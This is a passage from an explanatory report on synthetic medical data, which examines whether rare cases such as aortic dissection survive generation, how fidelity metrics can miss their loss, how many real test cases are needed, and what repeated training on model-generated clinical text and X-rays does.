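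This result concerns algorithms that fail to fit a rare record in their training data. If a generator has dropped the record, even an algorithm that memorises everything can only predict the case from other subpopulations. The prediction may be good enough for an aortic dissection patient with typical pain and a very high D-dimer, who resembles many other patients. It is more likely to fail for one whose main symptom is weakness in one leg.

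The argument also helps explain why differential privacy makes models less accurate. With a small epsilon, differential privacy prevents a model from memorising any single record's label. In an experiment Feldman cites, models trained with differential privacy recognised 98% of handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for the same models trained without it, and 82.7% of house numbers in street photographs, compared with 92.8%.

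Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared models that had seen a given image with those that had not. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6.

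That difference is modest, partly because some of the memorised images were mislabelled. The effect of individual images is better evidence. For 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set), the chance of a correct answer depended substantially on particular memorised training images, and for 1,298 of these it depended on just one training image.

Memorisation mattered much less for handwritten digits, which vary less than photographs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports support for the theory from images and text, but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps models handle new combinations of features, so losing those examples could do wider damage.

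### One synthetic file or twenty

In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) ran the best-known experiment on minority groups. They used six datasets: two artificial ones and four on census incomes, breast cancer, prostate cancer and Covid-19 patients in Mexico. For each dataset, they trained 20 generative adversarial networks on the same real records, each from a different random start, and generated one synthetic dataset from each network. They then trained a small neural network on each synthetic dataset and averaged the 20 predictions. They call this method a deep generative ensemble.

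The table shows how well the models did on real records that the generators had not seen. The score is again the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Training data | Average of six datasets | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| One synthetic file, one model | 0.889 | 0.869 |
| One synthetic file, several models averaged | 0.897 | 0.895 |
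| 20 synthetic files merged into one | 0.912 | 0.895 |
| Five synthetic files, one model each, averaged | 0.920 | 0.926 |
| 20 synthetic files, one model each, averaged | 0.929 | 0.942 |

Averaging several models trained on one synthetic dataset helped only a little, so most of the benefit came from using several generators. Overall, the ensemble of 20 performed about as well as the model trained on real data. It did better on the Covid-19 and income data and slightly worse on the other four datasets.

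Van Breugel and colleagues tested performance on minority groups using only the Covid-19 data, and defined the groups by uncommon values of single attributes. Models trained on one synthetic file did worse than the model trained on real data for most of these groups, even where they did about as well overall. The ensemble consistently did better than the real-data model.

Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that the synthetic records outperformed the real ones they came from because the ensemble worked like data augmentation. The 20 files together held 20 times as many records as the original, and their variety made the averaged model less sensitive to quirks of the real sample. That could matter most for small groups, where a few unusual people can skew a model. But the result comes from one dataset, and the groups were still present in the training data.

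Averaging also reduces errors that differ between generators. Suppose each generator's average D-dimer for dissection patients has a random error of about 400, plus a shared error that makes it 1,000 too low. Averaging over 20 generators would reduce the random error to about 90 but leave the shared error at 1,000.

Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, give this a general form. For m independently generated files, the expected squared error of the averaged prediction is

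(variation between generators and between models) ÷ m + everything else

The last term includes the generators' shared bias, chance features of the real sample and unavoidable noise. Two files give half of the possible benefit, ten give 90% and 100 give 99%. Tests on seven datasets broadly agreed with this. Decision trees, which change a lot when the data change slightly, improved clearly with more files, while a stable regression method hardly improved. Even when the generators shared one privacy budget, with an epsilon of 1.5, more files almost always helped.

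These are average errors, so they do not show what happens to a small group. The formula still suggests a limit for rare cases. Making more files helps if dissections sometimes disappear because of an unlucky random start, since some of the 20 files will contain them, but not if the training objective makes every generator ignore them.

Andrey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict income from synthetic American Community Survey records and measured the loss in performance for each group. The loss was usually larger for Black people than for White people, even without privacy noise. With their best generator, AIM, and no privacy noise, the same ranking score (multiplied by 100) fell by 0.7 points for White men and 1.3 for Black men.

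Fitting a separate generator to each group had mixed effects. With MST, a simpler generator, it made Black men's synthetic records more realistic, reducing the average error in tables of two attributes from 16.0% to 6.9%. But the classifier's loss for Black men rose from 8.0 to 16.2 points. Andrey and colleagues suspect that the separate generators missed information that had little effect on these tables but was important for predicting income.

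Synthetic data do not always harm smaller groups. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), pretraining on synthetic X-rays improved results in nearly all demographic subgroups.

### When extra minority records help

A hospital that keeps its real records could add synthetic dissections to them. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, analyse when this helps, assuming that the aim is to do equally well on the common and the rare class. They show that training on the mixed data minimises

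the balanced error
+ (share of common-class records − ½) × (error on the common class − error on the rare class)
+ (share of synthetic records) × (error on synthetic rare cases − error on real rare cases)

The second line is the effect of wrong frequency, and the third is the effect of wrong features. Adding synthetic rare cases shrinks the frequency effect but gives more weight to any flaws in the generator. To balance the chest-pain file, the network would have to add 99,920 synthetic dissections to the 40 real ones. The frequency term would then be zero, but half of the training records would be synthetic, and the model would learn about dissection almost entirely from the generator.

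Extra records can help if the imbalance pulls the model away from the best balanced solution, but it doesn't always do so. In one of Ma and Zhang's examples, the two classes form clouds of the same shape at equal distances on either side of zero. At the best solution, both classes pull a simple linear model equally, so changing their proportions makes no difference, and flawed synthetic records can only add bias. In their simulation of this example, with 100 rare and 2,000 common records, none of the realistic generators improved the results, and most made them worse as the number of synthetic records grew. Only records drawn from the true distribution helped.

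When imbalance does cause errors, the right number of synthetic records depends on how the generator is wrong. In another example, the classes differ on one feature, which averages 0 in the common class and 1 in the rare class, but a flawed generator produces rare cases that average 0.5. Adding enough synthetic records to balance the classes leaves an error however large the dataset is, but adding four times as many makes the frequency bias and the feature bias cancel out.

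If the generator gets a feature wrong, changing the number of synthetic records can't remove the resulting bias as long as they remain a substantial share of the data. Suppose dissection patients and others have the same average cholesterol, but the generator makes it too high in dissection patients. The model would learn to treat high cholesterol as a sign of dissection.

Because it is usually unclear which situation applies, Ma and Zhang recommend trying several amounts and keeping the one with the lowest balanced error on real validation records. In their tests on hospital records with thousands of cases of each outcome, the best amount ranged from well below full balance to above it. The method would be much less reliable for dissection, because if the network set aside ten of its 40 cases for validation, one patient would change the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. The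 theory also assumes large samples and a fixed number of features.

Checking synthetic rare cases against the original records can make them look more valid than they are. Some generators create a new record by placing it between two real rare cases. If those two cases remain in the comparison data, the new record's nearest neighbour is likely to be one of them, so the record looks valid whether or not it is. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) withheld some real rare cases from the generator and compared the synthetic ones with those. It found that the usual check had underestimated the share of invalid records in 96–99% of the settings tested.

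### Whether the model signals doubt

There is little reason to expect a model to report low confidence when it misses a dissection, though low confidence would make the error less dangerous. A classifier divides 100% of the probability among the diagnoses it was trained on, so a model trained without any dissections assigns all of it to other diagnoses. If a patient with a dissection looks like a typical coronary patient, the training data would support high confidence in a coronary diagnosis.

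An unusual test result doesn't necessarily make a model less confident. D-dimer levels in the blood rise with both aortic dissection and a clot in the lung. Suppose a simple model trained on data without dissections has learned that the odds of a lung clot double with every extra 200 nanograms of D-dimer per millilitre, and it gives a patient at 140 a 1% chance of one. For a dissection patient at 3,000, it would multiply those odds by about 20,000 and report a lung clot with over 99% confidence. The usual treatment for a lung clot is a blood thinner, which can be dangerous for a patient with a dissection.

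Van Breugel and colleagues found that models trained on one synthetic file were overconfident in regions with few real records, even close to the boundary between two classes. Training several models on that file hardly helped, because they had all learned from the same generator's mistakes. Models trained on files from different generators disagreed more in those regions, which gave a better warning that their predictions might be wrong. At a given level of confidence, the combined predictions of these models were also right more often than those of the models trained on one file. But the findings about sparse regions come from plots of artificial data with two features, which is far simpler than a patient's record. The plots also do not show how a model behaves when a whole disease is missing.

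Testing the model on part of the same synthetic file can add to the false confidence. Across five datasets, these tests gave an average ranking score of 0.841, compared with 0.738 on real records. Testing on files from the other 19 generators gave 0.724, slightly below the real-record score.

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal mistakes only where the generators differ. If all 20 generators left out dissections, the 20 models could agree that a dissection patient has acute coronary syndrome.

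## How to measure whether rare cases survived

The hospital network has the real records, so it can check whether its synthetic chest-pain file preserved the aortic dissection cases. Most standard scores won't show whether it did, because they compare the two files as a whole and the 40 dissection patients are only 0.04% of the data. Scores for the dissection patients alone can reveal a loss, although chance makes them imprecise with so few patients.

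### Comparing columns and pairs of columns

The simplest check compares how often each value occurs in the two files. For a column of categories, a common measure is

distance = ½ × sum over all categories of |share in the real file − share in the synthetic file|

If a generator replaces all 40 dissection cases with other patients, the distance for the diagnosis column is 0.04%, which is smaller than the error from ordinary chance. A perfect generator that draws 100,000 patients from a population that is half women will typically miss the correct share of women by about 0.13 percentage points.

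The formula also works for tables that combine two or more columns, such as diagnosis and age band. But only 40 records in 100,000 have changed, so the distance can't exceed 0.04% for any table, however detailed.

Evaluators often compare correlations between numerical columns. Suppose the standard deviations in the file are 15 years for age and 1,000 nanograms per millilitre for D-dimer. Suppose also that the 40 dissection patients are on average 11 years younger than the other patients, and their D-dimer is 2,860 nanograms per millilitre higher. Deleting all 40 would change the correlation between age and D-dimer by less than 0.001.

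Kulynych and colleagues say that comparing all pairs of columns is common practice, but warn that good results support only the analyses tested. For some simple models, such as logistic regression, a close match on small tables limits how much the model's average error can change. Similar limits are hard to derive for more complex analyses, and a limit on average error is little help in judging how the model does on 40 patients.

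### Telling real records from synthetic ones

Another popular score, the propensity score mean squared error (pMSE), depends on how well a classifier can tell the files apart.

1. The evaluator merges equal numbers of real and synthetic records.
2. A classifier learns to estimate the probability that each record is synthetic.
3. The evaluator calculates the average of (estimated probability − ½)² over all the records.

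The pMSE is 0 if the classifier can't tell the files apart and 0.25 if it assigns every record to the correct file with probability 1. If the synthetic file has no dissections, an ideal classifier gives the 40 real ones a probability of 0 of being synthetic and every other record a probability of almost exactly ½. The pMSE is then 40 × 0.25 ÷ 200,000, or 0.00005.

Statisticians often divide the pMSE by the value expected from chance, since any classifier finds some accidental differences. For a logistic regression on two files of equal size, the expected value is the number of terms divided by eight times the number of merged records. With 50 terms, including one for dissection, losing every dissection would raise the ratio from 1 to about 2.6, which a careful analyst might investigate. If the model also had a term for each of the 1,225 pairs of columns, the ratio would rise only to about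 1.06, so a more thorough classifier can make this loss harder to see.

NIST's free evaluation tool, SDNist, plots the classifier's estimates instead. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* explains that if the real and synthetic files are indistinguishable, their peaks match at 50%. The method is good at exposing impossible records, such as a seven-year-old widow. But if the peak for the real chest-pain records were ten centimetres tall, the 40 dissections would form a bar 0.04 millimetres tall at the edge of the plot. It would be more useful to list the real records that the classifier rates most likely to be real, because the dissections would be at the top.

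### The Fréchet distance for images

For synthetic images, the usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance. A neural network called Inception v3 turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. The evaluator then fits one multidimensional bell curve to the features of the real images and another to those of the synthetic images, and measures how far apart the curves are. Tam and Engelhardt (2025), in *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*, give the formula:

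FID = ‖μ − μ̃‖² + tr(Σ + Σ̃ − 2(Σ^½ Σ̃ Σ^½)^½)

Here μ is the average of the features, Σ is their covariance matrix, a tilde marks the values for synthetic images, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

Suppose the network also shares an X-ray of each patient, and one feature tracks the width of the aorta, which is three standard deviations greater in dissection patients. Deleting those patients' 40 X-rays would add about 0.000005 to the distance, while shifting that feature by one standard deviation in every X-ray would add 1.

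The distance is calculated only from averages, standard deviations and correlations. Two sets of images that agree on these have a distance of zero, even if one contains a few extreme images and the other has none. The distance can also miss defects in individual images. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) examined two sets of synthetic mammograms whose distances were 22 and 43, within the range of 10 to 50 that earlier work had reported for such images. Some of the mammograms still contained distorted shapes.

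Radiologists can spot an unrealistic image, but Tam and Engelhardt argue that people are poor at judging whether a whole collection has the right mix of images. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images and found that 101 reported an automated quality check, but only 50 included evidence from human readers.

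Tam and Engelhardt propose a score that is more sensitive to extremes. It turns each feature value x into a point on a circle, at an angle of T × x for some small number T, and compares the average point for the real images with the average for the synthetic ones:

score = average over all features of |average of e^(iTx), real − average of e^(iTx), synthetic| ÷ T

Every point stays on the circle, so one huge value can't dominate the average, and the averages for small T still carry information about the tails. The score revealed clinically relevant differences between real chest X-rays and synthetic ones from an advanced generator. But it would probably still miss the dissections if applied to the whole file. With T at 0.1, losing them would change the score for the aorta feature by about 0.001, while two perfect sets of 100,000 images would typically differ by about 0.004 by chance, so the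 network would have to compare the dissection X-rays separately.

### Counting the members of a group

The most direct check is to count the dissections in both files. Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, turned this into a measure called log disparity:

log disparity = log(odds of belonging to the group in the synthetic file ÷ odds in the real file)

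A value of zero means the group has the right share. Bhanot and colleagues adapted a US rule of thumb for detecting discrimination, under which one group's success rate should be at least 80% of another's. They flag a group as misrepresented if the ratio of odds is below 0.9 and as severely misrepresented if it is below 0.8, with matching limits for overrepresented groups. They also test whether each difference could be due to chance and mark groups that are missing.

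A file with ten dissections instead of 40 has a ratio of 0.25, well below the limit. Smaller losses are harder to detect. If both files have 100,000 records, the number of dissections must fall from 40 to 24 before the difference is statistically significant, or lower still if the network tests many groups at once. But the network can generate as many synthetic records as it needs. In a million records, a perfect generator would produce about 400 dissections, with a standard deviation of 20, so a count below 320 would be clear evidence of a fault.

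Bhanot and colleagues applied the measure to published synthetic data from HealthGAN, a type of generative adversarial network. In a synthetic version of some intensive-care records, Black patients and patients who had died were heavily under-represented. A researcher using this data to study deaths in intensive care would have had too few of the most important cases.

Their data on Americans' sleep show what a count can miss. The synthetic file had roughly the right share of people in most age groups, including those aged 75 and over, although it had too few women of that age. But it reproduced the older people's sleep patterns over time much less well than those of people aged 15 to 24. Bhanot and colleagues found this by drawing up a real and a synthetic time series for each group, scoring how closely they matched, and comparing the group's score with everyone else's:

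time-series log disparity = log(match between real and synthetic series for the group ÷ match for everyone else)

The result depends on how one defines a match. People aged 25 to 34 seemed well represented when measured by correlation, but under-represented when measured by how often the two series rose or fell together. The measure also does not detect when a generator does badly for everyone, because if the match is equally poor inside and outside the group, the ratio is 1 and the log disparity is zero.

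### NIST's scores for subgroups

The main score in SDNist extends the comparison of columns to combinations of several. The tool chooses a number of columns, k, and tabulates every combination of their values in both files. It repeats this for different sets of k columns and converts the average distance between the tables into a score:

k-marginal score = 1,000 × (1 − average distance)

Identical files score 1,000. Losing all 40 dissections would lower the score by at most 0.4 points, but the tool is more informative when it scores groups separately.

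Sen and colleagues collected 453 protected versions of the same census extracts, made with 33 techniques. Using four-column tables, they calculated separate scores for the four largest combinations of race and sex. Groups whose members were spread across more combinations of attributes generally scored lower, although some techniques did about equally well for all four groups.

To help interpret the scores, the tool compares them with the effect of discarding real records at random. A score equivalent to a 15% subsample means the synthetic file differs from the real one about as much as a random 15% of the real records would. This helps with large groups, but the four-column score is of little use for 40 patients. If dissection patients were spread evenly over 1,000 combinations of values, even a perfect generator would score only about 40 out of 1,000, because the 40 real patients would,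 on average, fall into fewer than 40 of those combinations. For a group this small, tables of one or two columns are more informative.

A generator can also score high by copying real records. One simple method with weak differential privacy (an epsilon of 10) scored 988, but every person with a unique combination of attributes in the real data reappeared unchanged in the output. Sen and colleagues therefore report both the score and the share of unique people who reappear. A network that checked only how well its dissection cases had survived might choose a generator that copied real patients' records into its output.

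### Whether synthetic records cover the real ones

Precision and recall separate two kinds of error that a single distance combines. Precision is the share of synthetic records that fall in regions where real records occur, and recall is the share of real records that fall in regions where synthetic records occur. A generator that produced only records of typical coronary patients would have high precision but low recall.

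Ahmed Alaa and colleagues developed versions of precision and recall that let the user decide how much of the data to treat as typical. Alpha-precision is the share of synthetic records inside the smallest region that contains a fraction α of the real data. Beta-recall is the share of real records inside the smallest region that contains a fraction β of the synthetic data. For a perfect generator, alpha-precision equals α and beta-recall equals β, whatever values the user chooses.

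Losing the dissections would reduce overall recall by at most 0.04 percentage points. But the method classifies each record individually, so the network can count how many of its 40 dissection patients the synthetic data cover. At a β of 0.95, even a perfect generator leaves out 5% of real patients, and many dissection patients could be among them because they are unusual. The network therefore needs a benchmark for its count, which it can get by repeating the calculation with a second set of real records in place of the synthetic ones.

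Both measures also depend on how the evaluator defines distance between patients. In a file with 50 unrelated numerical columns, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random patients averages 100. The difference in D-dimer between a typical dissection patient and a typical coronary patient adds only about eight to that. A synthetic coronary patient could therefore count as covering a real dissection patient. Using only the columns that matter for diagnosis would reduce this risk.

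Comparing extreme values is simpler and doesn't require a distance measure. The 99.9th percentile of D-dimer is the value that 100 of the 100,000 patients exceed. If 35 of those 100 have dissections, deleting those 35 lowers the percentile to about the 135th-highest value in the real file. But a generator that produced no dissections could still match the real percentile if it produced too many lung clots, which also raise D-dimer. More extreme percentiles are unreliable because so few patients exceed them. If ten patients on average should exceed a value, a perfect generator will usually produce between five and 15.

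### Testing a model on real patients

None of these scores measures whether a model trained on the file will recognise a dissection. The usual way to check is to train a model on the synthetic data and test it on real data.

1. The network sets aside some real patients before it fits the generator.
2. It fits the generator to the remaining patients and draws a synthetic file.
3. It trains one model on the synthetic file and another on the real records that the generator learned from.
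4. It tests both models on the patients it set aside.

The model trained on real records is needed for comparison because dissection is hard to recognise even with good data, so low sensitivity alone doesn't prove that the generator failed. Setting the test patients aside before training the generator keeps their details out of the synthetic file, where the model could learn them and make the result look too good.

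Since overall accuracy hardly changes when a model misses dissections, the network should report sensitivity, false alarms and the total penalty for both kinds of error. Suppose the model in the earlier example that detects 80% of dissections, with a total penalty of 3,600, was trained on real data. A model trained on synthetic data misses 12 of the 40 dissections and raises 1,500 false alarms, for a total of 3,900 at the same penalty per error. The real data seem better, but the synthetic data would have seemed better if the second model had detected two more dissections.

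The test also covers only one task and one type of model. A file might be good enough to train a dissection detector but still give the wrong death rate for dissection patients.

### How many real cases a test needs

Suppose a model detects all 40 dissections in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^40, which is at least 5% for any m up to 7.2%. At 95% confidence, the model could therefore still miss up to about one dissection in 14. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of cases, gives an upper limit of 7.5%.

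The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of cases. The last column assumes 40 dissections per 100,000 visits.

| Real dissections tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible | Chest-pain visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 25,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 50,000 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 100,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 250,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 750,000 |

The uncertainty is larger when the model misses some cases. Detecting 32 of 40 dissections is consistent with a true sensitivity of about 65% to 90%.

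Testing two models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because only the patients on whom they disagree affect the result. But there may be few such patients. If two equally good models disagree about six dissections, there is a 22% chance that one of them is right about at least five.

Generating more synthetic records does not help here, since the uncertainty comes from the number of real patients in the test.

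### Why one synthetic file is not enough

A single synthetic file may be unusually good or bad. Drawing several files from one generator shows how much results vary from sampling, which matters most when the files are small. It does not show how much results depend on the random starting point of the generator's training. Measuring that requires training the generator several times as well.

Suppose one training run in ten loses the dissections. A network that fits one generator has a 10% chance of seeing the problem, while one that fits 20 has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. The average over the 20 runs could still look acceptable, so the network should also report the worst result.

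Passing this test shows that the method is usually reliable, but the network still has to check the file it plans to release. The comparison files can stay inside the network, which avoids the extra privacy risk of publishing many copies. But the checks also use the real records, so under differential privacy, publishing their results or using them to choose which file to release takes up part of the privacy budget.

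### When there are too few real cases to check

Many organisations turn to synthetic data because they have too few real cases of some kind. Kulynych and colleagues point out that this creates a circular problem, because only real cases can show whether the synthetic ones helped.

A shortage of real cases can be manageable, because testing usually takes less data than training. An organisation with a few hundred real cases might be unable to train a good model but still be able to tell whether synthetic data improve it. With hardly any real cases, it has no reliable way to tell. *Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data Generated To Augment Small Sample Datasets* (2022) notes that it may be hard even to split a small dataset into parts for training and testing.

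The chest-pain network has barely enough real cases to run a test. Its 40 dissections are few for either training a generator or testing, and any patient set aside for the test can't be used for training. The real cases must also represent the patients the model will be used on. Kulynych and colleagues describe a hospital that adds synthetic records to its training data and sees better results in its own tests. If another hospital with different patients then uses the model, the improvement could disappear or reverse, and the first hospital would have had no way to know.

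If an organisation makes synthetic data only to protect privacy and has plenty of real cases, it can run the checks itself and publish the results with the file.

### Synthetic test patients

One response to the shortage is to make the test cases synthetic as well. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, developed a method called 3S Testing, which works as follows:

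1. Fit a generator to the real test set, including the patients outside the small group.
2. Generate many synthetic members of the small group.
3. Measure the model's performance on them.
4. Repeat with several generators, and use the differences between their results to estimate the uncertainty.

This can help even though all the information comes from the same test set, because a generator can learn relationships from the whole set and apply them to the small group. If blood pressure rises with age in much the same way for everyone, the generator doesn't have to learn this again from a handful of patients. Its estimate for the group may then be slightly biased but much less affected by chance.

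Van Breugel and colleagues evaluated synthetic test sets on five medical and financial datasets, using a much larger set of real records to determine the true accuracy. The synthetic test sets generally estimated accuracy for small groups better than the real test set did. For groups defined by two attributes, such as race and sex, the average error was 11.9 percentage points with synthetic test data and 20.3 with real test data.

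These results don't extend to a group of 40, because the two-attribute comparison excluded combinations with fewer than 100 records. In a separate test with fewer than ten real members in the group, the estimates were good, but the uncertainty ranges were 10 to 20 percentage points wide, and the researchers advised collecting more data. For a rare disease, even those ranges may be too narrow. If a model is right about eight of ten real patients, those patients alone are consistent with a true rate between 49% and 94%. The synthetic range can be narrower only because it relies on the assumption that relationships learned from other patients also hold in the small group.

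A group's size did not reliably predict the error. In one dataset, the estimate was off by 17.6 percentage points for a group that made up 9% of the records, but by no more than about three points for three smaller groups. Van Breugel and colleagues also found that a small decline in the overall match between synthetic and real data could greatly increase the error, so a good overall match would not guarantee an accurate estimate.

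Assuming shared relationships is risky for aortic dissection because the disease differs from the conditions around it. Suppose one generator makes the training data and another makes the test data, and both make dissection patients look more like patients with acute coronary syndrome. A model that learned this distortion would do well on the synthetic test patients and badly on real ones. Using several generators would not reveal the problem if they all made the same mistake. 3S Testing could help the network find groups that need more study, but it can't replace a test on real dissections.

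### New statistical checks for medical images

In November 2026, statisticians from Virginia Tech and three other US universities published another approach in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that the approach combines statistics with computational topology, which describes shapes by properties such as how many separate pieces and holes they have. The method could detect structure in an image that averages and correlations miss.

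The team wants to know whether synthetic images could replace patients in trials of new scanners. They compared synthetic mammograms with real ones at different radiation doses and are talking to the US Food and Drug Administration about adapting the method for its reviews. William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes a 2025 paper, co-authored by the mathematician GuanNan Wang, that also tests how closely synthetic medical images match real ones.

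A set of synthetic mammograms could replace patients in a scanner trial and lead to the right conclusion about radiation dose without including a rare type of tumour. To find out whether such tumours survived, an evaluator would have to apply the method to images of those tumours separately, and would again need enough real examples.

### A protocol for the chest-pain file

The network could combine these checks as follows.

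1. **Define the case and the cost.** Before fitting a generator, doctors decide which records count as dissections, which subgroups matter (such as patients with diabetes) and how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed dissection. They also set the results that would stop the release.
2. **Look for more real cases.** Records from earlier years or other hospitals could supply a separate test set. About 300 dissections would be enough to show a miss rate below 1%, if the model missed none.
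3. **Use every case for testing.** If no more cases are available, the network divides its patients into four parts with ten dissections each. It fits the generator to three parts, trains a model on the synthetic records and tests it on the fourth. After four rounds, every real dissection has served once as a test case, although each generator has learned from only 30.
4. **Repeat with different random starts.** Twenty starts in each round would require 80 generators. This is feasible for many tables, since the generators in the 3S Testing study took between about two and 40 minutes each to train. The 80 runs still test only 40 real patients, so they don't narrow the range in the table above.
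5. **Count the dissections.** The network fits the final generator to all the records and draws a million synthetic patients. If fewer than 320 have dissections, it stops. It also counts the dissections in the file it plans to release.
6. **Compare the dissection patients separately.** It compares their age, D-dimer and diabetes rate with the real values, and checks two-column tables for combinations that doctors consider important. To see how much difference chance could explain, it repeatedly draws random samples of 40 from the real dissection patients, allowing repeats. An average D-dimer of 430 instead of 3,000 would be a clear failure even if the count were perfect.
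7. **Publish the results with the file.** The network reports sensitivity with its range of uncertainty, false alarms, total cost and the worst of the repeated runs, after checking that these figures don't reveal anything about individuals. If the models detected 32 of the 40 dissections, it would state that the true sensitivity could be as low as 65%. For dissection patients with diabetes, of whom it has about one, it would state that the file can't support any conclusion.

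## What controlled medical experiments show

Language models now draft discharge summaries and X-ray reports, and hospitals store the text in patients' records. If developers train new models on those records, whatever the earlier models left out becomes rarer in the training data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme version of this loop, in which each model was trained only on the previous model's output. Other medical experiments test a single round of training on synthetic data, which is closer to what happens when a hospital network shares one synthetic file.

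### Four rounds without real records

Each of the repeated-training experiments followed the same steps.

1. The researchers trained a model, called generation 0, on real records.
2. This model produced as many synthetic records as it had learned from.
3. They took a fresh copy of the original model, from before any training on these records, and trained it on the synthetic records alone. This was generation 1.
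4. They repeated the second and third steps until they had generation 4.

Each generation started from the original model, so only the training data changed between generations. This rules out repeated retraining, which can itself make a model worse, as the cause of any decline.

The text experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports and 790 mixed clinical notes. A larger version of GPT-2 wrote discharge instructions from patients' diagnoses and medicines. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model with about 65 times as many parameters as the small GPT-2, was trained on 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients. R2GenGPT wrote reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. It received the real images in every round, and only the reports it was trained on were synthetic. A diffusion model was trained on 5,534 X-rays and generated new ones.

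| Experiment | Measure | Start | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reports, text only | Different words | 12,078 | about 200 |
| Mixed clinical notes | Different medical terms | 656 | 222 |
| Glaucoma notes | Different words | 11,195 | 37,456 |
| Discharge instructions | Practical instructions per 1,000 words | 7.89 | 1.18 |
| Reports written from X-rays | Share of reports that are unique | 96.2% | 0.9% |
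| Reports written from X-rays | Average sensitivity for five serious findings | 80% | 8% |
| Synthetic X-rays | Share that appear to show men | 53% | 70% |

The clearest loss of rare cases was in the text-only X-ray reports. By generation 4, a sample of them contained no mention of a mass, a nodule or a fracture. Masses and nodules can be signs of lung cancer. The reports still mentioned pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, which are common findings. (A figure caption attributes this result to the discharge instructions instead.)

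The number of different words in the glaucoma notes more than tripled, but many of the new words had nothing to do with medicine. Terms for the different types of glaucoma, which doctors need to distinguish to choose a treatment, became 78.5% less frequent.

The synthetic X-rays lost variety in a similar way. Common findings such as an enlarged heart stayed about as frequent, while signs of pneumonia became rarer. The patients' apparent ages also clustered around 60. A separate program classified the images, so some of these changes could be due to its errors as the images became blurrier.

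### Normal reports for abnormal X-rays

R2GenGPT had a better chance of keeping rare findings than the text-only models because it received a real image each time. But by generation 4 it produced only about 90 different reports for 9,781 X-rays. He et al. also found that false reassurance, meaning reports of no acute findings for patients who had a serious one, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

The 40.3% may understate how often the model missed serious findings. The paper describes it as four in ten reports, and 95.2% of generation-4 reports described the X-ray as normal. If 40.3% is a share of all reports, both figures are consistent with about 42% of patients having a serious finding and the model calling nearly all of their X-rays normal.

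The results for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, contradict each other. In one analysis, the model's sensitivity to it fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of X-rays in which the model reported a pneumothorax rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. The model also called 95.2% of the X-rays normal.

A flaw in the word search could explain the rise. To measure sensitivity, a program looked for the name of each finding and checked the 30 characters before it for a negation. In a stock sentence such as "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax", the "no" comes more than 30 characters before "pneumothorax", so the program would wrongly count a collapsed lung as present. If the other analysis used a similar search, its 95.2% may be the share of reports that contain a stock sentence about a normal chest.

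There is a smaller inconsistency in the reported fall in an overall safety score: it is 55% in a figure caption, from 0.843 to 0.381, but 70% in the text. The caption must be closer, because a third of the score depends on how rarely the model invents findings, and the rate of invention stayed at about 20%. That part alone contributes about 0.27, more than the 0.25 that would remain of the whole score after a 70% fall.

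### How word choice may have sped up the loss

Chance can't explain losses this fast. Each round of text-only X-ray reports had 216,307 examples, so a finding in 1% of them would appear more than 2,000 times. Perfect generators would probably keep such a finding for thousands of rounds, according to the formula of Suresh and colleagues.

The settings for choosing words are a likely cause. He and colleagues generated these reports at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 95%, which together can remove even fairly common findings. If the model gave a 90% probability to an ordinary word and 10% to one that begins the description of a fracture, the temperature would lower the 10% to about 4%, and top-p would then discard the fracture word.

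The other text models used similar settings, and R2GenGPT used beam search, which also favours probable text. The main experiments include no comparison with plain sampling, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from retraining and how much from these decoding settings. The distinction matters for prevention, because changing a setting is much easier than finding more real records.

### The damage after one round

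A single round did much less damage. Four models each wrote discharge summaries for the same 25 patients. One model had been trained on real summaries and the other three on synthetic ones. Two doctors, who did not know which model had written which summary, corrected the 100 summaries until they were fit for use.

The doctors changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and 65.4% after one synthetic round. After two and three synthetic rounds, they changed 87.6% on average. The uncertainty range for the 56.8% figure runs from 46.9% to 66.7%, so the decline in quality after one round may be due to chance. Even the model trained on real summaries saved the doctors little work, because they had to rewrite more than half of its text.

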